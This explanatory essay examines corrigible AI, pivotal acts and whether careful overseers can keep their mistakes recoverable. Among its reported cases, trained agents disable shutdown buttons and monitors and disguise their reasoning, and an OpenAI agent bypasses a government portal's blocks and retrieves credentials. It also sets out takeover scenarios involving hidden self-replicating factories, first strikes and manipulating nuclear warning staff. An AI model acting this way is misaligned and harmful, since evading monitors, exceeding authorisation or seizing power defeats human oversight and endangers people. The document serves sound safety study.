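# Pivotal acts, irreversibility and the limits of careful oversight of corrigible AI

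## The dispute: can careful overseers make a corrigible AI's mistakes tolerable?

Some AI safety researchers want advanced AI systems to be corrigible. A corrigible AI helps its overseers correct it, redirect it and shut it down, and it obeys them after warning them of the consequences. Its overseers are the person or group whose instructions and corrections it accepts. Max Harms, a researcher at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls them "the principal".

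The argument for making AI corrigible is that developers will probably get something wrong. They may specify a goal badly, training may give the system a goal nobody intended, or they may change their minds after release. An AI that protects its goals would resist correction. In an October 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Harms proposed making corrigibility the AI's only goal, with no moral values, because he thinks other goals give the system reasons to resist shutdown.

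His standard illustration is a person asking the AI for coffee. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025), the AI checks that the cup will not burn the person, that nobody will mind its taking the coffee, that nothing will spill and that the errand will do no irreversible damage before it brings the coffee. It checks for side effects but leaves the person to decide whether coffee is a good idea.

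That division of labour is why a corrigible AI carries out its overseers' errors so faithfully. Potham and Harms wrote dozens of short cases for training language models, each with a verdict on whether the AI behaved corrigibly, and many readers would admire several of the acts judged not corrigible. In one case, an AI ordered to throw out all the food in a pantry gives the unexpired cans to a food bank instead. In another, an AI ordered to cut waiting times at a clinic notices that elderly patients cannot keep up with the new schedule and slows it down for them. Both are judged not corrigible because the AI replaced the instruction with its own judgement of what would be good.

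In two of the cases that pass, the AI's obedience leads to harm. In one, the overseer orders a new algorithm for a company's manufacturing robots, which the AI expects to raise both output and the defect rate. The AI installs it, reports the trade-off with data, and keeps running it as the defects mount, ready to switch back if told to. In the other, the overseer sees a burglar and orders the AI to kill him. The AI warns that nobody will be able to correct this afterwards and suggests disabling him instead. The overseer insists, and the AI kills the burglar.

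In both cases the AI carries out the order and tells the overseer about the drawback, before acting in the burglar case and afterwards in the factory case. If the factory order was a mistake, the company has lost some money on bad products and can return to the old algorithm that afternoon, but a death caused by a mistaken order to kill can't be undone.

A common reply to the worry about faithful execution is that overseers can be careful. They can take their time, ask the AI what might go wrong, watch the results of an order and cancel it if they are bad. Harms lists overseers misunderstanding a warning among the risks of his approach, and he thinks judicious use can deal with such risks. Potham and Harms also want the AI to stop and ask for guidance before any irreversible or ambiguous decision, so that errors nobody can correct do not accumulate.

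The reply makes two separate claims. The first is that careful people make fewer mistakes. The second is that the mistakes they do make will usually be recoverable, meaning that people can notice them in time and fix them, and that the fix does far less harm than the mistake would have done. The reply depends mostly on the second claim, since no group of people runs a powerful technology for years without error. Ordinary engineering also depends on mistakes being recoverable. In the interview, Harms gives the example of engineers who build an aeroplane, see it crash and then redesign it. He adds that if a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work) kills everyone, nobody is left to redesign it. He was speaking of mistakes in building the AI, whereas the dispute here is whether a mistake in using it could be just as final.

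### The acute risk period

Whether careful overseers can make a corrigible AI's mistakes tolerable depends on what they want the AI for. Some proponents of corrigible AI, including Harms, mainly want to use it to end the acute risk period. This is the time during which some actor could build an AI that destroys or permanently disempowers humanity, and nothing reliably prevents it.

MIRI was using the phrase by 2017. In the strategy notes for that year's fundraiser, MIRI (2017) argued that reaching a good long-run future would require a stable period in which people could work out what such a future looks like. The acute risk period would have to end first, and ending it would require a technology that reduces the risk. MIRI thought the most likely way to get one soon enough was to use artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do) for a small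 set of concrete science and engineering tasks. It wanted that AGI to have only the capabilities the tasks required, because it expected every further capability to make the system harder to align with its developers' intentions.

MIRI put the steps in this order because it expected a catastrophically bad result if people made irreversible decisions about the long-term future under strong time pressure. Ending the acute risk period first would remove that pressure, so the irreversible decisions could wait. But whatever ends the period has to happen while the pressure is still on, so if that step is itself irreversible, somebody will still be making an irreversible decision in a hurry. A defender of the 2017 picture can answer that a narrow technical step settles much less than a blueprint for the whole future would, though how much less depends on the step.

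MIRI has since changed its approach. In its *2024 Communications Strategy*, MIRI said its objective was to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. The earlier approach still matters because the argument about irreversible acts developed around it.

Some writers use "acute risk period" more broadly. *Acute Risk Period*, a stub entry on LessWrong, a discussion site that hosts much of this debate, applies the term to any time when people could destroy all of civilisation, including by nuclear war. On this definition, the period ends only once humanity has spread so far across the stars that no single act could kill everyone, and no single action will bring that about soon. The argument needs the narrower meaning, in which the danger is an AI that somebody might build and the remedy is whatever reliably stops them from building it.

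### What counts as a pivotal act

A pivotal act is a single action, by one actor, that ends the acute risk period or greatly raises the chance of a good outcome. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. The usual reference is *Pivotal act*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment. The entry defines the term as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later.

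The time span is extravagantly long to discourage people from applying the term too loosely. Arbital calls a term "guarded" when people have a motive to stretch it, and "pivotal act" is guarded because researchers like to believe that their work matters. Suppose a funder offers grants for AI safety. An applicant would rather write about self-driving cars putting lorry drivers out of work than about controlling a machine smarter than its makers, because she knows she can finish the first paper. So she argues that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries hostile to each other, and that hostility makes an AI arms race harder to prevent. Even if every link holds, her paper is still only one small influence among very many.

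A card game in the same entry illustrates the threshold. The deck has many ordinary cards and a few aces, which represent superintelligences, red for good and black for disastrous. Dealing continues until the first ace appears, so the chance of a good ending is the share of aces that are red. An ordinary card, such as a better chess program, does not affect how the game ends. A card that raises the share of red aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal. One that raises it from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal, and a card that slows the dealing by 1% is not pivotal either. A joker that permanently stopped any ace from appearing would be hugely significant, though not necessarily good.

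Arbital's most detailed real-world example of a pivotal act is an AI that copies fifty human researchers into computers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed, so that they do more than a year of thinking every hour. The researchers might still fail to work out how to make AI safe, but the act would change the odds enough to qualify as pivotal. A limited AI that stopped anyone from creating a hostile superintelligence would also qualify, but curing cancer would not. Arbital lists a unified world government with strong powers to monitor dangerous technologies as a borderline case.

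Until November 2021, the term "pivotal event" also covered disasters. It meant any event that decisively settled a win or a loss, and the first example given was an AI without human values taking over the universe. LessWrong's *Pivotal Acts*, an index of posts on the subject, dates a long dialogue between Yudkowsky and another AI researcher, Richard Ngo, to 15 November 2021. The next day an editor rewrote the Arbital entry, with Yudkowsky's agreement, so that only good events count. Researchers had been asking each other how hard a pivotal act would be, and the answer changes completely if destroying the world counts as one. The bad events are now called "existential catastrophes".

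The edit tidied up the language and also made success part of the definition. If overseers order a drastic action and it goes wrong, it was never a pivotal act. So it isn't reassuring that pivotal acts are good by definition, because overseers have to give the order before they know whether the action will count as one.

The Arbital definition also does not require force, secrecy, permanence, or one company acting against everyone else's wishes, though people tend to read these into it. Its example of preventing hostile superintelligences includes the remark that in the nice case the prevention would be temporary. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, criticised the forceful version in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), where he described people who think that the only or best way to reduce existential risk is for a team with a safe AGI to shut down all other AGI projects forcibly, even if without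 violence. His sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, contrasted a single large act of this kind with a process that involves more actors and less extreme risk-taking.

### The argument

With these terms in place, the strongest objection to relying on careful overseers runs as follows.

1. Care makes overseers' mistakes tolerable largely because people can undo them. (See *How careful oversight makes a mistake recoverable*.)
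2. Ending the acute risk period takes a drastic act. (See *Why ending the danger is said to need a drastic act* and, for the objections, *The case against planning to act alone* and *Reaching the same result through many smaller steps*.)
3. Nobody can undo that act's important effects. (See *Which effects of the proposed acts could be undone*.)
4. So at the moment that matters most, care cannot keep mistakes recoverable. (See *What overseers can still check before an act they cannot undo* and *Comparing one irreversible act with a slower process*.)

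The first three premises support the conclusion in the fourth line, so anyone who rejects it has to deny one of them. The first looks the safest. It includes the word "largely" because care also prevents mistakes, and the conclusion is consistent with that. Careful overseers may still be much less likely than careless ones to order the wrong thing, but if they do, they lose the chance to correct it.

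The definition of a pivotal act does not establish premises 2 and 3, which are both claims about the world. Something can matter for a billion years without being drastic. It can also last without being irreversible, which here means that the people affected have no practical way to undo it that they could bear. A single act may have some effects that people could reverse within a week and others that they could never reverse, and premise 3 holds only if the effects that matter are irreversible.

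The importance of each premise also depends on the others. If a gradual route could end the acute risk period, the overseers would not need a drastic act, and it would matter much less that drastic acts are hard to undo. If people could call off the drastic act halfway, premise 2 could be true without doing much to weaken the case for careful oversight.

The argument assumes that the AI really is corrigible, which is far from certain. Harms calls his own plan extremely dangerous and thinks slowing AI development would be much wiser, and nobody has yet shown that training can produce a corrigible AI at high levels of capability. In the argument, the AI reports honestly, asks before doing anything irreversible and would shut down on command, and the error is entirely the overseers' own. They might believe that a rival project is months from building something lethal when it is years away, or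 misjudge how a nuclear-armed government will respond when its data centres stop working. The AI tells them what it expects to happen and that they will not be able to take the order back. They discuss it and confirm the order, and the AI obeys, as it did with the burglar.

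## How careful oversight makes a mistake recoverable

The argument's first premise is that care makes overseers' mistakes tolerable largely because people can undo them. We can test this premise by following a single order from start to finish. When the overseers give the order, the AI asks what they mean by it. It forecasts the consequences, warns them about the bad ones and waits for them to confirm. If they do, it tries the order on a small scale while they watch the results. If the results are bad, they call the order off and repair the damage.

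### Before the AI acts

People leave a lot out when they give orders. Potham and Harms imagine someone telling a corrigible AI to maximise a company's profits. Before acting, the AI asks over what period, which methods are off limits, and whether it should point out harms to outsiders. It also promises that the person will be able to change or halt the order at any time. These questions catch orders whose wording doesn't match what the person meant. An owner who wanted steady growth can say so before the AI closes the research department to improve this year's figures.

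The forecast helps overseers catch a different kind of mistake, in which they meant exactly what they said but did not foresee the result. In another example, an AI told to draw cats checks for nasty side effects and starts drawing. It then mentions that the pictures will probably use up some of the art supplies and asks whether there is a way to draw that uses less. Very little is at stake, but the overseer learns about an irreversible effect while most of the paper is still unused.

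The next step is confirmation, which Harms illustrates with overseers who order a bioweapon. An AI with good values of its own would refuse. Harms thinks a corrigible AI should check repeatedly that the overseers understand the consequences and are not making a mistake, then wait a reasonable time and confirm again. After that, it should build the weapon. He calls misuse probably the greatest flaw of his approach, and he places the responsibility for sane and ethical behaviour largely on the overseers. Members of the public who use the AI would not get the same obedience, because the overseers can tell it to refuse such requests from users, though they can also withdraw that instruction.

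Repeated checking should work well against slips, because someone who misread a warning or approved the wrong item on a list will often spot the error when the AI asks again. It does much less about a false belief. If the overseers want the weapon because they wrongly think an enemy is about to use one, they will give the same answer three times. If the AI knows better and tells them, the warning could save them, but if it has the same bad information, the conversation won't reveal the error. Even an everyday order can pass every check and still be wrong, and checking has further limits when the plan is drastic.

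All of these steps happen before the AI acts, so they can only make a mistake less likely. If overseers order the AI to build a bioweapon and later change their minds, they can still destroy the stock. Once somebody releases the weapon, the overseers lose that option, however many times the AI asked beforehand.

### Once the AI has started

Potham and Harms want a corrigible AI's actions to be "easy to reverse and abort", plainly visible, and understandable to a person who takes the time to think about them. In their clearest example, an AI finds a refrigerator door open and does not know whether somebody left it open on purpose. If the AI closes the door and the owner wanted it open, the owner can open it again later and let the food warm. If the door was left open by accident and the AI doesn't close it, the food spoils and nobody can undo that. So the AI closes the door, then tells the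 owner in case the reason for leaving it open was urgent.

The AI can reason this way without knowing what the owner wants. It compares what would happen if each guess were wrong, and picks the action that leaves the owner able to choose either option. Likewise, when it notices that it is using more resources than it needs, it cuts back, because the owner can spend them later but cannot recover them once they are gone.

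In one of the less clear cases, an AI that speaks no English considers learning it so that its owner can correct it in words. It recognises that knowing English might turn out to be a flaw that nobody can remove, but judges this very unlikely and goes ahead. It tells the owner that if this is a mistake, it will stop and do its best to forget. The offer is honest, but the AI may not be able to forget, and it relied on its own estimate of the risk when it decided to go ahead.

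In these cases nobody has told the AI what to do, so it keeps things reversible by default. Overseers can override that default with a direct order, as the one who saw the burglar did.

Overseers can keep a mistake small by running a trial first. A shop can try new prices in one town, and a clinic can run a new schedule one morning a week. Harms wants developers to treat the AI itself this way, raising its intelligence gradually, stopping when they see an anomaly, and partly reversing the last increase if necessary. A trial helps only if the order has a small version that behaves like the full one. Some orders have no small version. For example, if a plan depends on surprise, a trial gives it away.

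Monitoring, aborting and reversing come next. All three were possible in the factory with the faulty algorithm, but the defective goods that had already left the building would still need a recall. Stopping and undoing are separate abilities, and overseers may have one without the other. For example, halting a mistaken demolition halfway doesn't restore the part of the house already knocked down.

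### Making an AI that accepts an interruption

An abort also requires an AI that lets its overseers interrupt it, and most goals give an AI some reason not to let them. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025; ICML 2026) proposes a way to remove that reason from nearly any goal without making the AI worse at its task.

The problem is easiest to see in a gridworld, a simulated world of square tiles. An AI agent earns a reward for reaching a target tile, but on the way it must cross a tile that may send a shutdown signal. A button off its path disables the signal. With only the target reward, the agent walks straight to the target and ignores any signal. If the designer punishes it for ignoring signals, it first takes a detour to press the button. If the designer rewards it for shutting down, it stays near the signal tile and tries to trigger a signal. The designer could also forbid pressing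 the button, but a more complex world has too many ways of blocking a signal for anyone to list.

Hudson's construction starts by giving the agent what it wants. Every action now comes in two versions, one that refuses corrections and one that accepts them, and refusing costs nothing. An agent that can refuse for free has no reason to spend effort on buttons. The next step changes how the designer scores the actions. Each action earns what it would have been worth under the original goal if the agent had refused corrections, whether or not it actually refuses. On top of that, the accepting version earns a small bonus. In symbols, if a₀ is the refusing version of an action and a₁ the accepting version, the new reward R for taking either version in situation s is

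R(s, a₀) = Q(s, a₀)

R(s, a₁) = Q(s, a₀) + δ

Here Q(s, a₀) is the total future reward the agent would expect from the refusing version under its original goal, with later rewards counting for less, and δ is the bonus. The agent also becomes myopic, meaning it cares only about the reward for its present choice.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that under the original goal, walking directly to the target while refusing shutdown is worth 10 points. Pressing the button first is worth 9 because of the delay, and walking directly while accepting shutdown is worth only 2 because the agent will probably never arrive. The original agent therefore walks directly and refuses shutdown. Under the new scoring, with a bonus of 1, walking directly and refusing is still worth 10, but walking directly and accepting is worth 11, and pressing the button and accepting is worth 10. The agent now does best by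 walking directly to the target and shutting down if the signal comes, as the designer wanted.

Hudson proves that, until somebody requests a correction, the transformed agent performs as well by the standards of the original goal as the original agent would. The proof assumes, among other things, that the same action has the same results whichever goal the agent has. It also assumes that sabotaging the correction channel leaves the agent at least slightly worse off, because otherwise the agent would have no reason to avoid doing so.

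The most important result for aborts is that the agent loses nothing if somebody stops an action already under way, because it receives its reward when it chooses the action, before carrying it out. Hudson calls goals with this property interruptible. He also proves that, when an agent has a rich enough set of actions to choose from, a goal can be interruptible only if it rewards the choice itself and ignores the results.

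Hudson tested the idea in two gridworlds. In the first, agents had to cross two tiles, each with a 90% chance of shutting them down. One tile stood for the overseers' official channel, which Hudson wanted the agents to respect, and the other for an unofficial channel, which he wanted them to disable. He trained 64 agents under each of five schemes. With both tiles active, the transformed agents accepted the official shutdown in 89% of runs, about as often as the signal came. Agents with an ordinary reward accepted it in 6%. Of the agents that could not refuse a shutdown, 62.5% learned to press the button that disabled the official channel.

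In the second gridworld, agents collected ripe and unripe fruit. Some of the unripe fruit was supervised, and picking it usually set off a correction that made the agent pick only ripe fruit from then on. Where fruit was plentiful, the transformed agents accepted a correction in about 98% of cases, compared with 5% for ordinary agents. They picked about one piece of supervised unripe fruit on average, while ordinary agents picked nearly eight. Picking unsupervised unripe fruit never set off a correction. Even in this toy world, then, a correction came only after somebody saw the agent make a mistake.

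In the third test, Hudson gave three language models 64 programming problems whose tests no honest solution can pass, and told them to cheat. A separate monitor model read their reasoning, and Hudson warned them in the prompt that their code would not run if the monitor caught them. When their stated goal was to pass the tests without getting caught, and they had a command to switch off the monitor, they used it 73% of the time. With the transformed goal, that fell to 1%. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to almost nothing.

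This is weaker evidence than the gridworlds provide. The prompt for the transformed goal told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor, "but without actually disabling the monitor", so the drop may largely reflect models following a plain instruction. Hudson expects that building the goal into training would make it more robust, but his experiment did not test this. The models also still cheated about 92% of the time. The transformation stops the agent from avoiding correction but does not improve the original goal, so somebody still has to catch the problem. In this experiment the monitor caught practically every attempt.

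Hudson warns that an agent that accepts every correction may do significant damage before anyone asks for one. His result means that the stop button would work if an overseer gave a mistaken order, but somebody would still have to see a reason to press it.

### How long a mistake can go unnoticed

In June 2026, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products. One task, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), was to use published statistics to find how much government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions. The model ended up inside a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance. It ran commands there, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had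 reached anyone's medical records.

OpenAI wrote in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to". Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that the portal had blocked the agent and that the agent had found a way round the blocks, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The agent was therefore acting without authorisation, not faithfully executing a mistaken order. The case is still a useful example of slow detection, because overseers cannot correct either kind of mistake until they know about it.

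Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the timeline from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent got into the portal early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI detected this more than seven weeks later, on 11 August, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026). The company waited until 10 September to tell Services Australia, by an email to an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the email about 36 hours later, and on 15 September, 88 days after the break-in, they confirmed that the portal had a security hole.

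OpenAI found the intrusion partly by luck. It was reviewing billions of old training and evaluation runs because its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. The Australian government's own systems had also missed the intrusion. OpenAI did not fully understand the intrusion when it first noticed it. Its September email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys, but according to IT-Online's report of the company's later public account, the model had retrieved credentials.

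A corrigible AI should do much better than this. The AI in the refrigerator case reports that it has closed a door, and one like it would presumably have reported the blocked request and asked what to do. So the seven weeks are a poor guide to how long a corrigible AI's overseers would take. But when the mistake is in the overseers' own order, they need to recognise that the results are bad as well as receive honest reports of them, and people confident enough to confirm an order three times may be slow to recognise this.

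Monitoring can improve. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that the company now watches its models in real time during tests, and that an alarm goes off if they use the internet unexpectedly. He said this allowed OpenAI to tell the government of New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours, as Infobae reported. Two days may well be soon enough to fix a statistics website, but it is too late to stop an action that is over in an hour.

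### What repair is worth

A simple model separates the care that prevents mistakes from the care that repairs them. The model is this reference's own, and its numbers are illustrative. Let p be the chance that an order is mistaken after all the questions, warnings and confirmations. Let d be the chance that somebody notices the mistake in time, r the chance that people can undo a mistake once they have noticed it, and L the loss if nobody does. Overseers repair a mistake only if they both notice it and can undo it, which has a chance of d × r. The rest of the time the loss stands. The expected loss from an order is therefore

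p(1 − dr)L

Suppose one order in ten is mistaken, and overseers notice 90% of mistakes in time and can undo 95% of those. They then repair 85.5% of their mistakes, and the expected loss is 0.0145L. If they can't undo any mistakes, r is zero and the expected loss is 0.1L, almost seven times as much, although the overseers are as careful as before. To get back to 0.0145L by prevention alone, they would have to cut the chance of a mistaken order from 10% to 1.45%.

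| Situation | p | d | r | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary order | 10% | 90% | 95% | 0.0145L |
| Overseers notice only half of their mistakes in time | 10% | 50% | 95% | 0.0525L |
| Overseers can undo only half of the mistakes they notice | 10% | 90% | 50% | 0.055L |
| Nobody can undo the mistake | 10% | 90% | 0% | 0.1L |
| Nobody can undo the mistake, but overseers make far fewer | 1.45% | 90% | 0% | 0.0145L |

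If an order is irreversible, the overseers can still prevent a mistake but cannot repair one. The AI's questions, its forecast and the repeated confirmation all lower p just as much as they would for a reversible order. So does waiting, if the overseers learn something in the meantime. For the ordinary order, better monitoring that raises d from 90% to 99% cuts the expected loss by more than half, to about 0.006L. When r is zero, the same improvement does not reduce the loss, because the overseers only find out sooner about a mistake they cannot fix.

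The model leaves out the time and resources that real repairs take. It also treats p, d and r as independent, although the belief that leads overseers to give a bad order may also stop them from noticing that it was bad. It has no separate symbol for a trial, which helps by letting overseers notice a mistake while the loss is still small. Aborting early still helps when an irreversible effect builds up slowly, because it saves whatever the effect has not yet reached. The zero in the table applies only to harm that is complete before anyone can react.

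A defender of careful oversight can fairly object to keeping p at 10% in the fourth row, because people take much more care over a decision they know is final. They might spend an afternoon on a new factory algorithm but a year on an order they could never take back. With a corrigible AI answering their questions throughout that year, they might get p down to 1.45% or lower. But at 1.45% they would still order the wrong thing about once in seventy times, and people usually become that reliable through practice, by making mistakes and correcting them. Overseers who give an irreversible order once, in a situation nobody has faced before, will not have had that practice.

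## Why ending the danger is said to need a drastic act

The argument's second premise is that only a drastic act can end the acute risk period. If a safer act would work, overseers would have no reason to order anything irreversible. Yudkowsky made the best-known case for this premise in 2022, in a numbered list of reasons why he expects AGI to kill everyone.

### Why one safe AI is not enough

Suppose one company builds an AGI, makes it safe and uses it only for harmless work. Other developers can still buy chips, and researchers keep improving algorithms and publishing them. Yudkowsky estimated that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to too. As the necessary computing power falls, weaker and weaker groups join them, and the first company's good behaviour does not make any of them careful. He thinks that even if all the big developers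 agreed to hold back, they would only postpone the disaster, unless hardware and software stopped improving everywhere.

So the company has to stop the others. Yudkowsky claims that it cannot do this with a weak pivotal act, meaning one that needs only an AI too weak to be dangerous. The company cannot stop its rivals with the abilities it already has, because they have similar abilities and do not want to be stopped. It would therefore need an AI that can work out things its developers could not, and an AI that capable could be dangerous. Yudkowsky uses burning all GPUs, the chips that train and run AI, as a rough measure of the power required, though he does not recommend doing it.

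Arbital's entry uses a deck of cards, in which the aces are superintelligences, to answer the common objection that companies will build the voice assistants consumers want and leave general AI alone. Companies may well build voice assistants first, but a voice assistant is an ordinary card, and the dealing continues after it. In these terms, Yudkowsky claims that no harmless card can stop the dealing or turn most of the black aces red.

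Arbital also describes an AI that is about as safe as anyone could imagine a useful AI being. Its operators do not trust it, so they let it output only proofs of theorems they chose in advance. A machine checks each proof and then discards it, so the operators learn only that the theorem is provable. An AI confined like this could hardly manipulate anyone, but nobody has thought of a theorem whose proof would save the world. The entry leaves open the possibility that a reader might think of one. Yudkowsky is more confident and says nobody has found a weak pivotal act because none exists.

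Yudkowsky's reasoning leaves some gaps. An AI might be useful because it is cheap and plentiful, even if it does nothing that a skilled person couldn't do. For example, a million competent programmers could check much of the world's software for security holes, but no company can hire that many. An AI that did this work would give its developers an ability they lack today, and it might be much less dangerous than an AI that designs new weapons. Yudkowsky could answer that secure software does not stop a rival from training its own AI. That is true, but stopping the rival in advance may not be necessary if it is enough to withstand whatever the rival builds.

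He also reasons about what one group could impose on everyone else. Governments could already close the largest data centres if they all agreed to, but they have not agreed. Even if no single developer can stop the others without a powerful AI, governments acting together may not need one.

Finally, an act can require great power without using force. Arbital's list of possible pivotal acts includes making some people far more intelligent than anyone alive today. That might need a very capable AI, but it would not damage anyone's computers. Yudkowsky considers force because these people would need time to solve the problem, and he expects the next developer to arrive within months or a few years.

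### Obedient AI in many hands

Yudkowsky mostly worries about AIs that escape their makers' control. Seth Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion but assumes that developers keep control. Herd expects the first AGIs to follow orders because he thinks obedience is easier to build than good values, and because the people who run AGI projects like power. His scenario therefore fits corrigible AI particularly well.

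Herd expects AI to improve fairly gradually, so the first AGI could not send out tiny robots to melt its rivals' chips. Its overseers would instead have to hack into other projects to sabotage them, then watch the whole world to prevent new ones. The attempt might fail or start a nuclear war. A company's leaders might lack the nerve to try. A government would be more likely to try, but also more likely to provoke a nuclear response.

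If nobody acts, AGIs spread, each with its own overseers and able to improve itself. Sooner or later, somebody orders an AGI to hide, build factories that copy themselves, grow more intelligent and take over. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the others, whatever they do, although everyone would be better off if nobody betrayed anyone. People who play such a game repeatedly can punish a betrayal in the next round, but there is no next round after a successful first strike.

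The comparison exaggerates how much most players would gain by attacking. Someone who would rather live in peace than rule over ruins has no reason to strike unless she fears that others will. Inspections and guarantees could reduce that fear, but they would do little about someone who prefers ruling to peace, and an AI that obeys such a person would not restrain them. Herd worries most about this kind of person. In reply to a reader, he argued that decent people hesitate to risk mass destruction, so the worst actor tends to strike first.

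The danger also grows with the number of groups that have an AGI. Suppose, for illustration, that each group has a 1% chance per year of ordering a strike, independently of the others. With nine groups, the chance of a year without a strike is 0.99⁹, or about 91%. With a hundred groups, it falls to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and Herd accepts that they have survived a fairly similar standoff so far. He thinks a handful of governments with superintelligences might survive one too, though not indefinitely. But nuclear deterrence works because an attacked country can usually tell who launched the attack and can still hit back. The attacker Herd describes stays hidden until it is strong enough to win outright. To deter it, the others would have to find its hidden factories in time or protect enough of their own forces to retaliate, and AGI might help with both.

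Herd considers other ways to end the danger. A few groups with similar values might carry out a pivotal act together, or a coalition might use its AGIs to watch everyone, perhaps with encryption to protect privacy. He hopes that leaders who talk to a superhuman AGI will grasp the danger, declare a worldwide moratorium on AGI development and use their own AGI to enforce it with as little force as possible. In a later edit, he wrote that the first groups to control AGI will probably attempt a pivotal act before AGI spreads, even if the act is risky.

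One reader objected that two of Herd's claims conflict. If whoever strikes first wins, then a strike can stop everyone else, so a well-meaning leader could use one as a pivotal act. If no strike can stop others from building AI, an attacker's victory will not last either. Herd agreed that the same abilities would serve for an attack or a pivotal act, but replied that a successful act can still be bloody and that decent people may put it off until it would be even bloodier.

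The reply works if the ruthless have more options, and someone willing to kill billions of people can win in ways that a responsible government would never consider. But the objection still limits Herd's argument. If two groups have similar AIs, he can't claim that it's hard for the leader to stop everyone but easy for a follower to take over, unless the follower is willing to destroy more.

### Whether attackers have the advantage

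Eli Tyre, whose conclusions Herd cites, tried to work out exactly when a pivotal act would be necessary. He thinks it would be necessary only if the kind of weapon that comes to decide conflicts between powerful AIs favours either the attacker or the more intelligent side, and if somebody can develop and use it cheaply or quietly.

Tyre explains what it means for a conflict to favour intelligence by imagining two AIs fighting with fleets of drones. One AI has a "smartness" of 100 and the other 150. The smarter one uses better tactics, so the other needs extra drones to compensate. If a few more are enough, people with large armies can contain an AI that is smarter than they are, but if it would take an enormous number, even a slightly smarter opponent is likely to win.

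Nuclear weapons show why it matters how hard a weapon is to make. They strongly favour the attacker, since a country can do little about a launch except threaten to retaliate. But they require scarce uranium and a complicated industry, so the international community has managed to limit their spread. Tyre thinks the world would have very little hope of controlling such weapons if anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

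Tyre expects his conditions to hold, mainly because the attacker chooses the weapon and needs only one route that works, while defenders have to protect them all. New technology also keeps changing the balance, as it did when armoured knights faced longbows and firearms, so a defence that holds against one generation of AIs may fail against the next a few months later.

A reader pointed out that by this reasoning Russia should easily have demolished Ukraine, because it had many ways to attack, but it didn't. Tyre was unsure what to make of this. He suggested that most aggressors want to conquer their enemies and take their possessions, and that Russia could destroy Ukraine with nuclear weapons if it wanted to. Herd's ambitious overseer presumably wants something left to rule, so this answer works better for an AI that wants everyone dead.

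Noosphere89 (2024), in *My disagreements with "AGI ruin"*, a point-by-point reply to Yudkowsky's list, rejects the need for a pivotal act largely because he doubts that future technology will strongly favour attackers. He accepts that biotechnology probably favours them today, but thinks people can reduce the risk without a pivotal act. Tyre's argument needs only one undefended route of attack, so this concession gives it some support. The two then disagree about whether defenders can close such a route before somebody uses it, and neither has strong evidence about weapons that do not exist yet.

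Tyre also assumes that humanity is politically unable to ban AGI at present. If it could, he thinks, it should simply do so. He may be right, but the comparison with weapons doesn't establish this. Training the most capable AI currently takes large data centres full of specialised chips, so AGI may turn out to be more like uranium than like two sheets of glass. Tyre would also accept an act backed by a country or a coalition of countries, rather than by one company alone, as long as it prevents others from developing the dangerous AI.

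### Whether people would let a defender act

In 2022, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes imagined that DeepMind builds an AGI that is safe and only does things the public would find acceptable. A year later, Meta accidentally builds an equally capable AGI that wants to kill everyone. Byrnes thinks DeepMind's AGI could not protect people unless somebody used it much more aggressively, for example to stop Meta's AGI from being built.

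Some of Byrnes's reasons are technical. An out-of-control AGI running in a New Zealand data centre could trick or bribe the people who operate nuclear warning systems and start a war that leaves its own computers undamaged. It might also build tiny self-replicating machines that spread across the world, if such machines are possible, and he suspects that only similar machines could stop them. Herd thinks an early attack of this sort is less likely because he expects developers to make the first AGIs obedient.

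Byrnes's other reasons concern institutions, and they are more convincing because they do not depend on any particular weapon. To repair every security hole, a defending AGI might need full access to military computers and the power grid. The people in charge would be reluctant to grant that access, especially to an AGI that was new to them. To find every new AGI project, it might have to break into secret military laboratories, and Byrnes cannot imagine DeepMind's managers approving that. The attacking AGI would not need anyone's approval. A corrigible defending AGI would wait for permission even when it expected the delay to be fatal.

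DeepMind could instead give its safe design to everybody. But Byrnes asks what happens if a later developer prefers its own design, or if eleven developers accept the gift and the twelfth refuses. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each developer independently has a 95% chance of accepting. The chance that all twelve accept is then 0.95¹², or about 54%. With fifty developers, it is about 8%. But their decisions might not be independent, since one frightening accident could persuade nearly all of them at once.

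The number of developers depends partly on how much hardware a dangerous AGI needs. Byrnes suspects that a single GPU can already do enough calculations per second to run a human-level AGI, and that researchers only have to find the right algorithm. Carl Shulman, another researcher, replied that a chip such as Nvidia's A100 may match the brain in calculations but probably has far too little memory. Governments can keep a list of the places where somebody could build a dangerous AGI if it needs a warehouse full of chips, but not if it needs only one chip.

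Shulman was also more optimistic about defence. He thought an aligned AGI with a head start could improve itself rapidly, expand into space too fast for anyone to catch up, and build protection against nuclear weapons, diseases and robots. It could do this without entering another country's territory, and it could persuade or trade with other developers. This is a serious alternative to attacking rivals, but overseers who let an AGI redesign itself and settle the solar system would still be taking a drastic step, and Byrnes doubted that a cautious company would allow it.

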